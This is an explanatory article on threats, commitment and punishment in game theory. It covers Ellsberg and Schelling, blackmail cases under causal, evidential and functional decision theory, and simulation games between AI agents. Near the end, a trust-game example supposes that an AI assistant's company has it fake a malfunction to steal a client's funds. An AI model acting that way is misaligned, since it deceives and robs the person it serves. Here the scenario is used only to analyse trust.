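# Refusing threats and the efficiency of punishment among AI agents that predict each other

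## What are threats, punishments and commitments?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a threat is one agent's plan to harm another if the other refuses a demand. The agent making the threat (the threatener) would rather not do the harm once the other agent (the target) has refused. Punishment is harm that an agent imposes in response to an act, at some loss to itself, under a policy meant to discourage that act. Threats and punishments both work by changing what the target expects, so they depend on how well each side can predict the other's choices. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to predict each other much better than people can, because one program can sometimes run or read another. Economists and strategists worked out the basic theory of threats and punishments in the 1950s, during the first nuclear arms race.

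### The threat game

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959, models coercion as a game between two players with two choices each. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the resistance or punish it. Ellsberg applied the same framework to blackmail and military deterrence, since both use threats to influence another party's choice.

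One of Ellsberg's cases was a 1958 bank robbery in New York, which Casselman retells with numbers in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A woman passed a teller a note claiming that the glass on his ledge held acid and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes. He handed over $3,420. Suppose the damage to the teller is 0 if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. If *q* is the probability that she carries out the threat after a refusal, the average damage from resisting is 100*q*, so he does better to comply whenever *q* is above 20/100, or 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

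The threatener has difficulty raising the victim's estimate of *q* above that threshold. Throwing acid in front of some ninety customers would bring the robber no money and a heavier sentence. Ellsberg observed that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat implausible from the start. He listed four ways around the problem: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or either appear or actually be irrational.

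A simpler set of numbers will serve from here on. The threatener demands something worth 4 to each side.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | 4 | −4 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −1 | −10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target knows these payoffs and knows that the threatener is free to choose at every step. The target can then reason backward from the end of the game. After a refusal, the threatener gets −1 if it carries out the threat and 0 if it doesn't, so it will drop the threat. The target therefore refuses, because it loses nothing by refusing and would lose 4 by complying. A threatener who can follow the same reasoning sees that it has nothing to gain by making the threat.

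This conclusion requires a stricter concept than the Nash equilibrium, the most common solution concept in game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player gains by changing only its own plan. "Punish every refusal" and "comply" form a Nash equilibrium in the game above, because the target prefers −4 to −10 and the threatener loses nothing by its plan when the target never refuses. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept of 1965, subgame perfection, excludes such cases by requiring each player's plan to be optimal from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. A threat that its maker would not want to carry out fails this test. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces Selten's idea back to Thomas Schelling, who had asked how anyone can make such a threat believable.

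### Commitment and credibility

Schelling's answer was that the threatener must give up some of its own freedom. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, and it is credible if others have good reason to believe it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated the idea with a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him but hopes to pay only $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher is useless, since the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet, which gives the seller good reason to believe that he will go no higher.

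The same device makes a threat credible. If the threatener in the running example would lose 3 by backing down after a refusal, but only 1 by carrying out the harm, it will do the latter. The target, reasoning backward as before, now expects to lose 10 by refusing and gives up the 4. Schelling distinguished such threats from warnings, which need no commitment because the speaker only reports what it would do anyway, as when a firm announces that it will match a rival's price cut.

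Most real commitments are less clear-cut than the bet, and even the bet can fail, since the seller could find the third party and pay him a little to release the buyer. People more often commit themselves by staking their reputation or by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company's threat to sue after a car accident is more convincing than a private citizen's, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Threateners can also divide a large threat into a series of small ones, so that they can show they mean it after the first few transgressions.

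Any commitment device must be in place and visible before the other side chooses. Schelling noted that the target of a threat can deter the threatener by committing itself to the forbidden act, or by showing itself too obstinate to heed threats, but only if it does so before the threatener has committed. After that, obstinacy only brings on the threatened harm.

How sure must a committed threatener be of success? Let *p* be the probability that the target complies. The threatener gains 4 with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it gets

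4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

This is positive only if *p* is above 1/5. At *p* = 1/10 the threatener loses an average of half a point per threat, and at *p* = 1/2 it gains an average of 1.5. So 1/5 is the chance of compliance above which a committed threat benefits the threatener. The bank teller's threshold also happens to be 1/5, but it is the chance of punishment above which a victim should comply. In the running example, that threshold is 4/10.

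In general, a threatener who would gain *g* from compliance and lose *c* by carrying out the threat needs a chance of compliance above *c*/(*g* + *c*). *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, has an example with other stakes. Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. By the formula, she needs the probability that Bob pays to be above 500/1,500, or one third. Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above one tenth and he cares only about this one encounter.

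A threatener does not have to commit to punishing every refusal. If the threatener in the running example commits to punishing half of all refusals, the target loses 5 on average by refusing, which is still more than the 4 it loses by complying. The threatener's own expected loss from a refusal falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of compliance it needs falls to 1/9. Schelling favoured such threats, which "leave some things to chance". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a modest probability of war may be enough to deter an enemy, and the smaller the expected loss from retaliating, the easier it is to believe that a country would accept it.

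### Chicken and the Ultimatum Game

When both sides can commit, they may fail to reach a deal. Schelling imagined two bargainers who make binding offers by letter, each signing before the other's letter arrives. They end up bound to incompatible positions, so there is no sale.

The standard model of this problem is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player wants the other to yield, and the worst result comes when neither does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates the game with two countries that claim the same territory and must each decide whether to mobilise. If only one mobilises, it takes the land without a fight, but if both do, war is likely. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one country mobilises, and a third in which each mobilises with some probability, so war sometimes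 breaks out.

The running example has nearly this structure once both players can bind themselves in advance. The threatener can commit to punish or make no threat, and the target can commit to refuse or be willing to yield. In one equilibrium, the threatener commits and the target yields, so the threatener gets 4 and the target gets −4. In another, the target commits to refuse and the threatener makes no threat, so both get 0. If both commit, the threatener gets −1 and the target gets −10. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

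In the Ultimatum Game, punishment means rejecting an offer. A proposer offers to split a sum, say 10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes its share, and if it rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about its own payoff will take 1 rather than nothing, so a proposer who expects this offers 1. But a responder who could convincingly commit to rejecting anything below 5 would get 5. The responder would lose its own share by rejecting a low offer, so this commitment is as hard to believe as any other threat that harms whoever carries it out.

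### What it means to predict another agent

So far we have taken *p* and *q* as given. In practice each side has to estimate them, which it can do in several ways.

The oldest way to predict an agent is by reputation, which uses its past behaviour as evidence of what it will do next. Statistical prediction extends this to strangers by using the behaviour of similar agents. An extortionist that knows three in ten firms of a certain kind pay up can set *p* at 0.3 without knowing anything else about its target. With the numbers above, it would make an average profit of 0.5 per threat. Simulation means running a copy or a model of the agent in the situation and watching what it does. An observer with access to an agent's source code may also be able to work out what the agent will do without running the code.

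People can use the last two methods on each other only loosely, by imagining themselves in the other's place. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that software is different because it is routinely copied, so an AI agent may well meet a copy of itself, or a near-copy trained with the same algorithm on similar data. The agent's code may also be public. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that are run by AI systems and whose donors insist on open source, so that each system can read the other's code before it decides. Having a neural network's code does not yet mean understanding it, and an observer will probably learn more from running a copy than from reading the code. Even with a perfect copy, the observer can predict well only if they can also give it the inputs the original will receive.

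If two programs each begin by running the other to learn its answer, neither ever finishes, a problem that doesn't arise when only one side predicts. An agent that is being predicted may also be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can give another $10, which triples on the way, and the receiver may send some of it back. A receiver who is certain that the $30 is real has no selfish reason to return any of it, but one who might be a simulation, run by the giver to see how it would behave, has good reason to be generous. The target of a threat could be similarly unsure whether it is real or a simulation.

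### Decision theories

Whether an agent should let another's prediction affect its choice depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to rate its options. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent could play this game against an exact copy of itself.

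Causal decision theory rates an act by its effects. A player's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so a causal decision theorist defects and ends up with 1. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it is evidence for. Cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates and gets 3. Functional decision theory rates an act by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure chose it wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The copy runs the same procedure, so a functional decision theorist also cooperates.

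Evidential and functional decision theory differ when an act is evidence of something that the decision procedure does not influence. For example, going to the doctor is evidence of illness, but staying at home does not make anyone healthier. On a simple reading of evidential decision theory, this evidence counts against going, and the theory's defenders have to explain why it should not, whereas functional decision theory gives the evidence no weight.

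An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before some piece of information arrived, and keeps to it afterwards. Once a credible threat has arrived, an agent who takes it as given compares −4 with −10 and pays. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it knew whether anyone would threaten it, which may be to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that such an agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. The essay adds that a purely causal decision theorist might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, yet would give in to one that was credible enough. But a causal decision theorist who can buy a binding device in advance, such as the house buyer's bet, has an ordinary causal reason to do so.

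### The efficiency of punishment

A punishment policy can change a lot of behaviour even if its author rarely punishes anyone. The efficiency of punishment is the amount of behaviour a policy changes relative to the total loss it imposes on punisher and punished. In the running example, each punishment takes 10 points from the target and 1 from the threatener, a total loss of 11. (The 4 points that a complying target hands over don't add to the total loss, because the threatener gains what the target loses.) Suppose a threatener makes the same committed threat to 100 targets. If 20 comply, it punishes the other 80, for a total loss of 880 points, or 44 for each target whose behaviour it changed. If 90 comply, the total loss is 110, or about 1.2 for each. If 99 comply, it is 11, or about 0.1 for each.

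Schelling wrote that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." He concluded that a deterrent threat cannot be too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. This assumes that nobody makes mistakes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he also stressed that deterrence becomes dangerous when there are false warnings or when one side misjudges the other's interests. The harm done in those cases grows with the size of the threat. A policy that is efficient in this sense is not necessarily a good one, since an extortionist's threats can be as efficient as a court's penalties.

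Better prediction could either deter threats or help them succeed. If a threatener can foresee that a target will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat, and the target keeps its 4 without suffering the loss of 10. But threateners and punishers can also use prediction to pick out those who will yield. Suppose that only 10 targets in 100 would comply. A committed threatener who cannot tell them apart gains 40 from those ten but loses 90 on the rest, so it would do better to threaten no one. If it can tell them apart, it threatens only the ten, gains 40, and never has to punish anyone. A threatener might also let targets foresee its commitment, so that some who would otherwise have refused comply. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two agents with visible source code who can simulate each other perfectly, and finds it just as plausible at first sight that the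 target's refusal prevents the threat as that the threatener's commitment forces the target to give in.

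## Why might a predictable agent refuse to give in to threats?

A refusal policy is a settled disposition to ignore threats, even after someone has made one. The case for such a policy is that a threatener who can foresee a refusal has no reason to make the threat. Suppose the threatener in the running example has bound itself to punish refusals and always predicts the target's response correctly. A target that would comply receives the threat and loses 4, while one that would refuse receives no threat and loses nothing. The target would lose 10 only if the threatener predicted wrongly, so it does better with a refusal policy.

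The threatener predicts how the target will behave once threatened, which may differ from what the target announces beforehand. A target that sincerely intends to refuse, but would change its mind when faced with losing 10, will comply, and a good predictor will foresee this. The policy therefore protects the target only if the target would actually refuse when refusing means losing 10 and complying means losing 4. Decision theories differ on whether refusing at that point can be rational.

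### Blackmail that depends on a prediction

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which introduced the theory of that name, describes a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The program sends the target a letter when it starts. Should a target who receives the letter pay?

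The program removes doubt that the blackmailer would carry out her threat, much as the house buyer's bet removed doubt about his highest price. Under causal decision theory, the target should pay, because the program is already running, nothing the target does now can affect the blackmailer's earlier prediction, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The target should also pay under evidential decision theory, because once the letter has arrived, refusing is evidence of the larger loss. A blackmailer who knows that her target follows either theory can safely run the program. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of both theories would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse, if offered it early enough.

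A functional decision theorist compares two hypothetical worlds. In the first, her decision procedure responds to the blackmail letter by paying, so the blackmailer predicts this and sends the letter, and she loses $1,000. In the second, her procedure responds by refusing, so the blackmailer predicts this and almost certainly doesn't send the letter. She refuses because the second world is better. The blackmailer's model of her decision procedure gives the same answer as the procedure itself for the same reason that two working calculators do, so her reasoning doesn't require any signal to travel back in time.

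If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never sends the letter to anyone who would refuse, so it is odd to ask what such a person should do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose she has a 0.09 per cent chance of mistaking someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. Someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse gets it 0.09 per cent of the time and then loses $1,000,000, an average loss of $900. Under functional decision theory, an agent should therefore refuse, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

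When the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so functional decision theory recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the agent pays, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.) The theory therefore recommends giving in to some threats, although people sometimes say it never does.

### Blackmail that only reports bad news

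Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a second case that looks similar but works differently. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as their main argument against evidential decision theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter requesting $1,000. In the letter, the predictor also states that it sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The case is called XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

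A homeowner who would pay gets the letter only when her house is sound, and one who would refuse gets it only when the house has termites. Under evidential decision theory, she should pay, because once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites and refusing would prove that there are. But her choice doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so the $1,000 buys her only the news that it doesn't. Any competent predictor who knows that she follows this theory can take money from her whenever her house is sound.

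Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on the termites. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, but for a slightly different reason. Under this theory, her decision influences whether she would have received the letter but not whether she has termites, and receiving a letter does no harm in itself. Levinstein and Soares calculate the expected loss as $1,000,000*t* for refusing and $1,000,000*t* + $1,000 for paying, where *t* is the chance of termites. The figure for paying is slightly too high if the predictor never errs, because a payer whose house has termites then gets no letter and keeps her $1,000. The true difference is $1,000(1 − *t*). With a 10 per cent chance of termites, a refuser loses $100,000 on average and a payer loses $100,900.

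| Decision theory | Mechanical Blackmail | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pay | Refuse |
| Evidential | Pay | Pay |
| Functional | Refuse | Refuse |

XOR Blackmail isn't a threat in the sense used here, since the predictor does not plan to harm anyone. A policy of refusing saves the homeowner some pointless payments but doesn't protect her house. In Mechanical Blackmail, the same policy prevents the harm itself, because the blackmailer starts the program only if she expects money. The argument for refusing threats depends on this effect, so XOR Blackmail doesn't support it. XOR Blackmail does show that an agent can give in for a bad reason, by treating its payment as a way to improve facts when the payment is only evidence about them.

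Evidential decision theorists can partly answer this objection. An agent who chose a policy before any letter arrived, judging each policy by what it is evidence for, would also refuse, because a policy of refusing is no evidence about termites. The problem comes from choosing after the letter has arrived. A standard defence of evidential decision theory is that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing further from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence does not help here, since even a homeowner with perfect self-knowledge would pay.

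### How many threateners must respond to a refusal?

The blackmailers so far have been perfectly or almost perfectly responsive, meaning that they threaten only if they predict that the target will comply. Other threateners may be unresponsive and threaten everyone, because they can't predict what the target will do, don't care, or have deliberately made themselves insensitive to refusal.

Let *u* be the share of potential threateners who are unresponsive, and suppose that the responsive ones predict perfectly. All of them threaten a target that would comply, so it loses 4 each time. Only the unresponsive ones threaten a target that would refuse, but it loses 10 to each of those. Its average loss per potential threatener is 10*u*, so refusing is the better policy if

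10*u* < 4, that is, if *u* < 0.4.

If 10 of 100 potential threateners are unresponsive, a complier loses 400 points in total and a refuser loses 100. If 50 are unresponsive, the refuser loses 500 and would have done better to give in to every threat.

This threshold holds only if unresponsive threateners always carry out their threats. If half of them back down after a refusal, the target loses an average of 5*u* by refusing, and refusing is the better policy up to *u* = 0.8. The threshold also holds only if the target can't tell the two kinds of threatener apart. If it could, it would pay the unresponsive ones, refuse the others and lose only 4*u*, though this would give threateners a reason to become unresponsive. Finally, the number of potential threateners must be fixed, but a target known to pay may attract more of them.

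The share *u* is the proportion of unresponsive threateners among everyone who might make a threat, not among those who actually do. If responsive threateners predict perfectly, they never threaten a refuser, so every threat a refuser receives comes from an unresponsive threatener. The policy will then seem to fail whenever someone makes a threat, even if it prevents nine threats out of ten. To judge the policy from experience, one would have to know how many threats it prevented.

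The second way in which threateners may fall short is by predicting badly. Suppose that all of them act on a prediction that is right with probability *r*, whether the target is a complier or a refuser. A complier receives a threat with probability *r* and loses 4*r* on average. A refuser receives one only by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*, and loses 10(1 − *r*) on average. Refusing is the better policy if

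10(1 − *r*) < 4*r*, that is, if *r* > 10/14, or about 0.71.

If the predictions are no better than a coin toss, an agent that refuses loses 5 and one that complies loses 2. If they are right nine times in ten, the agent that refuses loses 1 and the one that complies loses 3.6.

This calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example never overlooks a payer and errs only by threatening some refusers. If errors occur only in that direction, refusing in the running example is the better policy as long as fewer than 40 per cent of refusers are threatened by mistake. The calculation also assumes that threateners carry out even mistaken threats. The program in Mechanical Blackmail guarantees this, but a threatener who was free to stop might do so on discovering the error.

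Unresponsive threateners and bad predictions can occur together. If a share *u* of threateners ignores predictions and the rest predict with accuracy *r*, the expected loss is 10[*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)] from refusing and 4[*u* + (1 − *u*)*r*] from complying. Setting the two equal and solving for *u* gives the largest share of unresponsive threateners at which refusing does at least as well as complying.

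| Accuracy of the responsive threateners | Refusing is better if the unresponsive share is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 71% | 0% |

All these figures depend on the size of the harm relative to the demand. If the target would lose *m* by complying and *h* by refusing, a policy of refusal is better only if the unresponsive share is below *m*/*h* when the rest predict perfectly, or if the accuracy is above *h*/(*h* + *m*) when all are responsive. For Bob, who stands to lose $10,000 if he doesn't pay Alice $1,000, the limits are 10 per cent and about 91 per cent. For the target of Mechanical Blackmail, who stands to lose $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1,000, they are 0.1 per cent and about 99.9 per cent. A refusal policy is therefore hardest to justify against someone who threatens great harm for a small sum, and a threatener that can easily do great harm can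 exploit this by keeping its demands low.

### Which predictions respond to the target's choice?

Even an accurate threatener may be unresponsive if its predictions don't depend on what this particular target would decide. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this problem for functional decision theory as a whole in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In Newcomb's problem, the theory's best-known application, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she foresaw that a person would leave behind a further $1,000 in plain view. MacAskill points out that she could make good predictions without any model of the person's reasoning. She might know only where the person comes from, and that Scots tend to leave the $1,000 while the English tend to take it. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this as a mere statistical correlation and so gives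 the same advice as causal decision theory.

Extortionists often predict in this way. The extortionist from earlier knew only that three in ten firms of a certain kind pay. Whether one particular firm would refuse doesn't change that figure, so the extortionist is unresponsive to that firm, and the firm can't prevent the threat by refusing. But if many firms decide by the same procedure, their decisions together determine the figure, and an agent that follows functional decision theory takes this into account.

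MacAskill doubts that a sharp line separates statistical regularities from the kind of predictions that matter to functional decision theory. He imagines a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last. At some point in the series, the recommendation of functional decision theory would have to change because of a tiny physical difference. He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer may be computing something different from ours, or the same thing in a different notation.

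Levinstein and Soares, who defend the theory, concede part of this. They say they need an account of when two algorithms are similar enough, and of what it means to suppose that a procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give. The difficulty matters a great deal if the opponent making the threat relies on a rough impression of the target. It matters less if the opponent runs a copy of the target, because it is then fairly clear what would change if the target were disposed to refuse.

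Conflicts between states are often of this second kind. Iran has resisted American demands for decades and has suffered sanctions and bombing. If all its opponents predicted well and threatened only when they expected it to yield, its record of resistance should have discouraged them. But successive American administrations have different aims and face different pressures at home, and each may persuade itself that Iran will give in this time. A threat made on that basis depends very little on what Iran would do.

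Iran's opponents also have their own interests in its nuclear programme and in the armed groups it supports. Some of their threats are therefore closer to warnings, since they might take the same action even if certain that Iran would never yield. A refusal policy can't deter an opponent from doing what it already has reason to do. When both sides have real interests at stake, a compromise may be better for both than continued refusal.

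Iran is an imperfect test of the theory. Its stance owes more to domestic politics and history than to any calculation about predictors, although a predictor would care only about how firm the stance is. Nobody can count the demands this stance has discouraged, and it is hard to know how Iran would have fared had it conceded more. The example does show why a reputation for refusing may not be enough, because the other side has to judge that reputation correctly and act on its judgment.

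### The threat has already arrived

Suppose the conditions for a refusal policy hold, but a nearly perfect predictor makes a mistake and threatens the target anyway. Why should the target still refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks a predictable agent should not refuse. His *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who can prevent a ruinous disclosure by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone in future. Functional decision theory still advises refusal, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he can't prove his opponents wrong from premises they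 would accept.

MacAskill's Bomb example makes the same objection with higher stakes. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn to death whoever takes the box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right-hand box. She would have left the other box empty if she had expected the person to take it. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, a person following functional decision theory would take the box with the bomb, because if the person's algorithm chose the left-hand box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb.

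MacAskill finds this absurd because the person can see the bomb. He proposes that any acceptable decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of what each option will lead to must choose the one with the best result. Refusing a threat violates this principle whenever the target is certain that the threatener will carry it out. In the running example, the target would choose −10 over −4.

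Defenders reply that one should judge a choice by how well the policy behind it does across all the situations the agent might have faced. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, responded that anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and should then compare policies using the probabilities that this process implies. Bomb seems absurd because it shows only the one case in which the policy of taking the left-hand box goes wrong. That policy kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost always costs $100. Someone would have to value their life at more than 10²⁶ dollars for the second policy to be better. People accept far larger risks of death to save much less than $100.

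MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities would mean ignoring what one has learned. For example, someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered they prefer hummus, should not order avocado because it once looked better. Demski answers that a policy can take new information into account, and that "order whichever you turn out to prefer" is a better policy than "always order avocado", even by the earlier probabilities. Similarly, a refusal policy can allow an agent to give in to anyone who shows clear signs of being unable to predict, and to refuse everyone else. But it can't allow the agent to give in merely because a threat has arrived, since good predictors would foresee that and make the threat.

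The two sides are in effect measuring success over different groups of people. Suppose the blackmailer with the 0.09 per cent error rate considers 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. She blackmails all the payers, who lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. She also blackmails about nine of the refusers, who lose $1 million each, or $9 million in total. The refusers lose less when everyone she considered is counted, but among those who received a letter, each refuser loses a thousand times as much as each payer.

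In reply to a reader, Schwarz accepted that purely selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is fairer to test each theory on the same decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and causal decision theory generally does better on that test. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves and not on which theory it follows. They admit that they can't yet define this class precisely, and both Schwarz and MacAskill regard that as a serious gap. Calculation can't determine which group of people to count. Given these figures, though, someone who expects to be among the 20,000, and does not yet know whether a letter will come, should want to be a refuser.

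### Good commitments or good acts?

One can accept that last conclusion and still think that a refuser who receives a letter acts irrationally. Derek Parfit took this position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people on a desert island, each able to see what the other is disposed to do. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out threats even when doing so is worse for him, and he has a bomb that could destroy the island. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set it off. The other could escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, because threatening him would then be pointless. Parfit thought it would be rational to acquire this disposition. But if the threat-fulfiller made a threat anyway, Parfit thought it would be irrational to ignore it, because both of them would die.

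Parfit returned to the subject in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), where he argued against David Gauthier's view that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Functional decision theory supports Gauthier's view, and Schwarz criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for overlooking how close their theory is to Gauthier's.

MacAskill defends a modern version of Parfit's distinction. He suggests using causal decision theory to assess acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its own effects. For someone who has been threatened, the right act may then be to give in, even though the right disposition is one that leads them to refuse. On this view, functional decision theory is a good account of which commitments to make but a bad one of which acts are rational.

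Yudkowsky and Soares consider this compromise unstable. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, it should also be rational to act as if one had, because that achieves the same result without the resources and foresight that binding requires. They think it a bad sign for causal decision theory that agents who follow it would choose to stop using it as soon as they could. Some causal decision theorists accept this and see nothing wrong with a theory that recommends different things at different times.

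An agent would usually make the same preparations under causal and functional decision theory, but the two theories can differ when a prediction has already been made. A causal decision theorist adopts a disposition for its effects, so it has reason to become an agent that refuses threats only to influence predictions that threateners have yet to make. Suppose that a threatener copied a program's code last week and used the copy to predict the program's response to a threat. If the program reconsiders its policy today, causal reasoning gives it no reason to refuse that threatener, because the prediction is in the past. Under functional decision theory, the program should still refuse, as long as the copy would have reasoned the same way and reached the same conclusion.

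Schwarz suggests that an agent can also be made to refuse by changing what it wants instead of its decision theory. An agent with enough pride, or enough desire for revenge, would rather suffer the harm than submit. In the running example, a target that follows causal decision theory would refuse even after the threat had arrived if it valued defiance at more than 6 points. A threatener who could foresee this would leave it alone, as it would a functional decision theorist. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason.

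Pride of this kind makes an agent refuse every threatener, including those who would have made the threat anyway. The agent gains from it only under the conditions worked out above. If more than 40 per cent of threateners are unresponsive, it would lose more by refusing than it saved, so a functional decision theorist who knew the share was that high would give in.

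## Who gains when one agent can predict the other?

The calculations so far assume that predicting the target takes the threatener no effort. In practice it does, so a threatener has to decide whether the information is worth the effort. A target that knows it may face a predictor can also change its behaviour, which can leave the predictor worse off than if it could not predict at all.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) covers both points with a model it calls a simulation game. The model takes any game in which two players choose at the same time and gives one of them, the simulator, an extra option. The simulator can give up an amount *c* of its payoff to accurately simulate the other player, learn which action that player will take, and choose the best reply. The other player doesn't know whether the simulator has done this.

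### What a prediction is worth

Suppose the simulated player takes action *b* with probability π(*b*), and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the simulator's payoff when it replies with action *a*. The value of information from simulating is

Σ π(*b*) max *u*(*a*, *b*) − max Σ π(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

where both sums run over the simulated player's actions and both maxima over the simulator's replies. This is the simulator's average payoff when it can fit its reply to each action, minus the most it can get on average from a single reply chosen in advance. The value can't be negative, because a simulator can always ignore what it learns.

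In the running example, suppose the threatener can simulate the target. The threatener can make a committed threat or no threat, and the target complies with probability *p*. Without a prediction, the threatener gets 5*p* − 1 on average if it threatens and 0 if it doesn't. With a prediction, it threatens only when the target will comply, and gets 4*p* on average before any deduction for running the simulation.

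| Chance of compliance | Best result without predicting | Result with a free prediction | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

The information is worth most at 20 per cent, where the threatener would otherwise be indifferent between threatening and doing nothing. It is worth nothing when the threatener is already sure what the target will do.

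The simulator would always simulate if the information were worth more than the cost of simulating, *c*, and never if it were worth less. A simulator that simulates only some of the time must therefore be indifferent between the two, so the information must be worth exactly *c*. Since that value depends on how the simulated player behaves, the simulated player must be just unpredictable enough to make it equal *c*.

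### How prediction can create trust

The main example in the paper is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Since Bobble would do better to cheat anyone who trusted it, Alice declines and neither gains anything.

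Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If she always did, Bobble would always cooperate, so she would be tempted to save the $7,000 and trust Bobble blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to cheat. In equilibrium, Alice therefore randomises whether to simulate, and Bobble randomises whether to cooperate.

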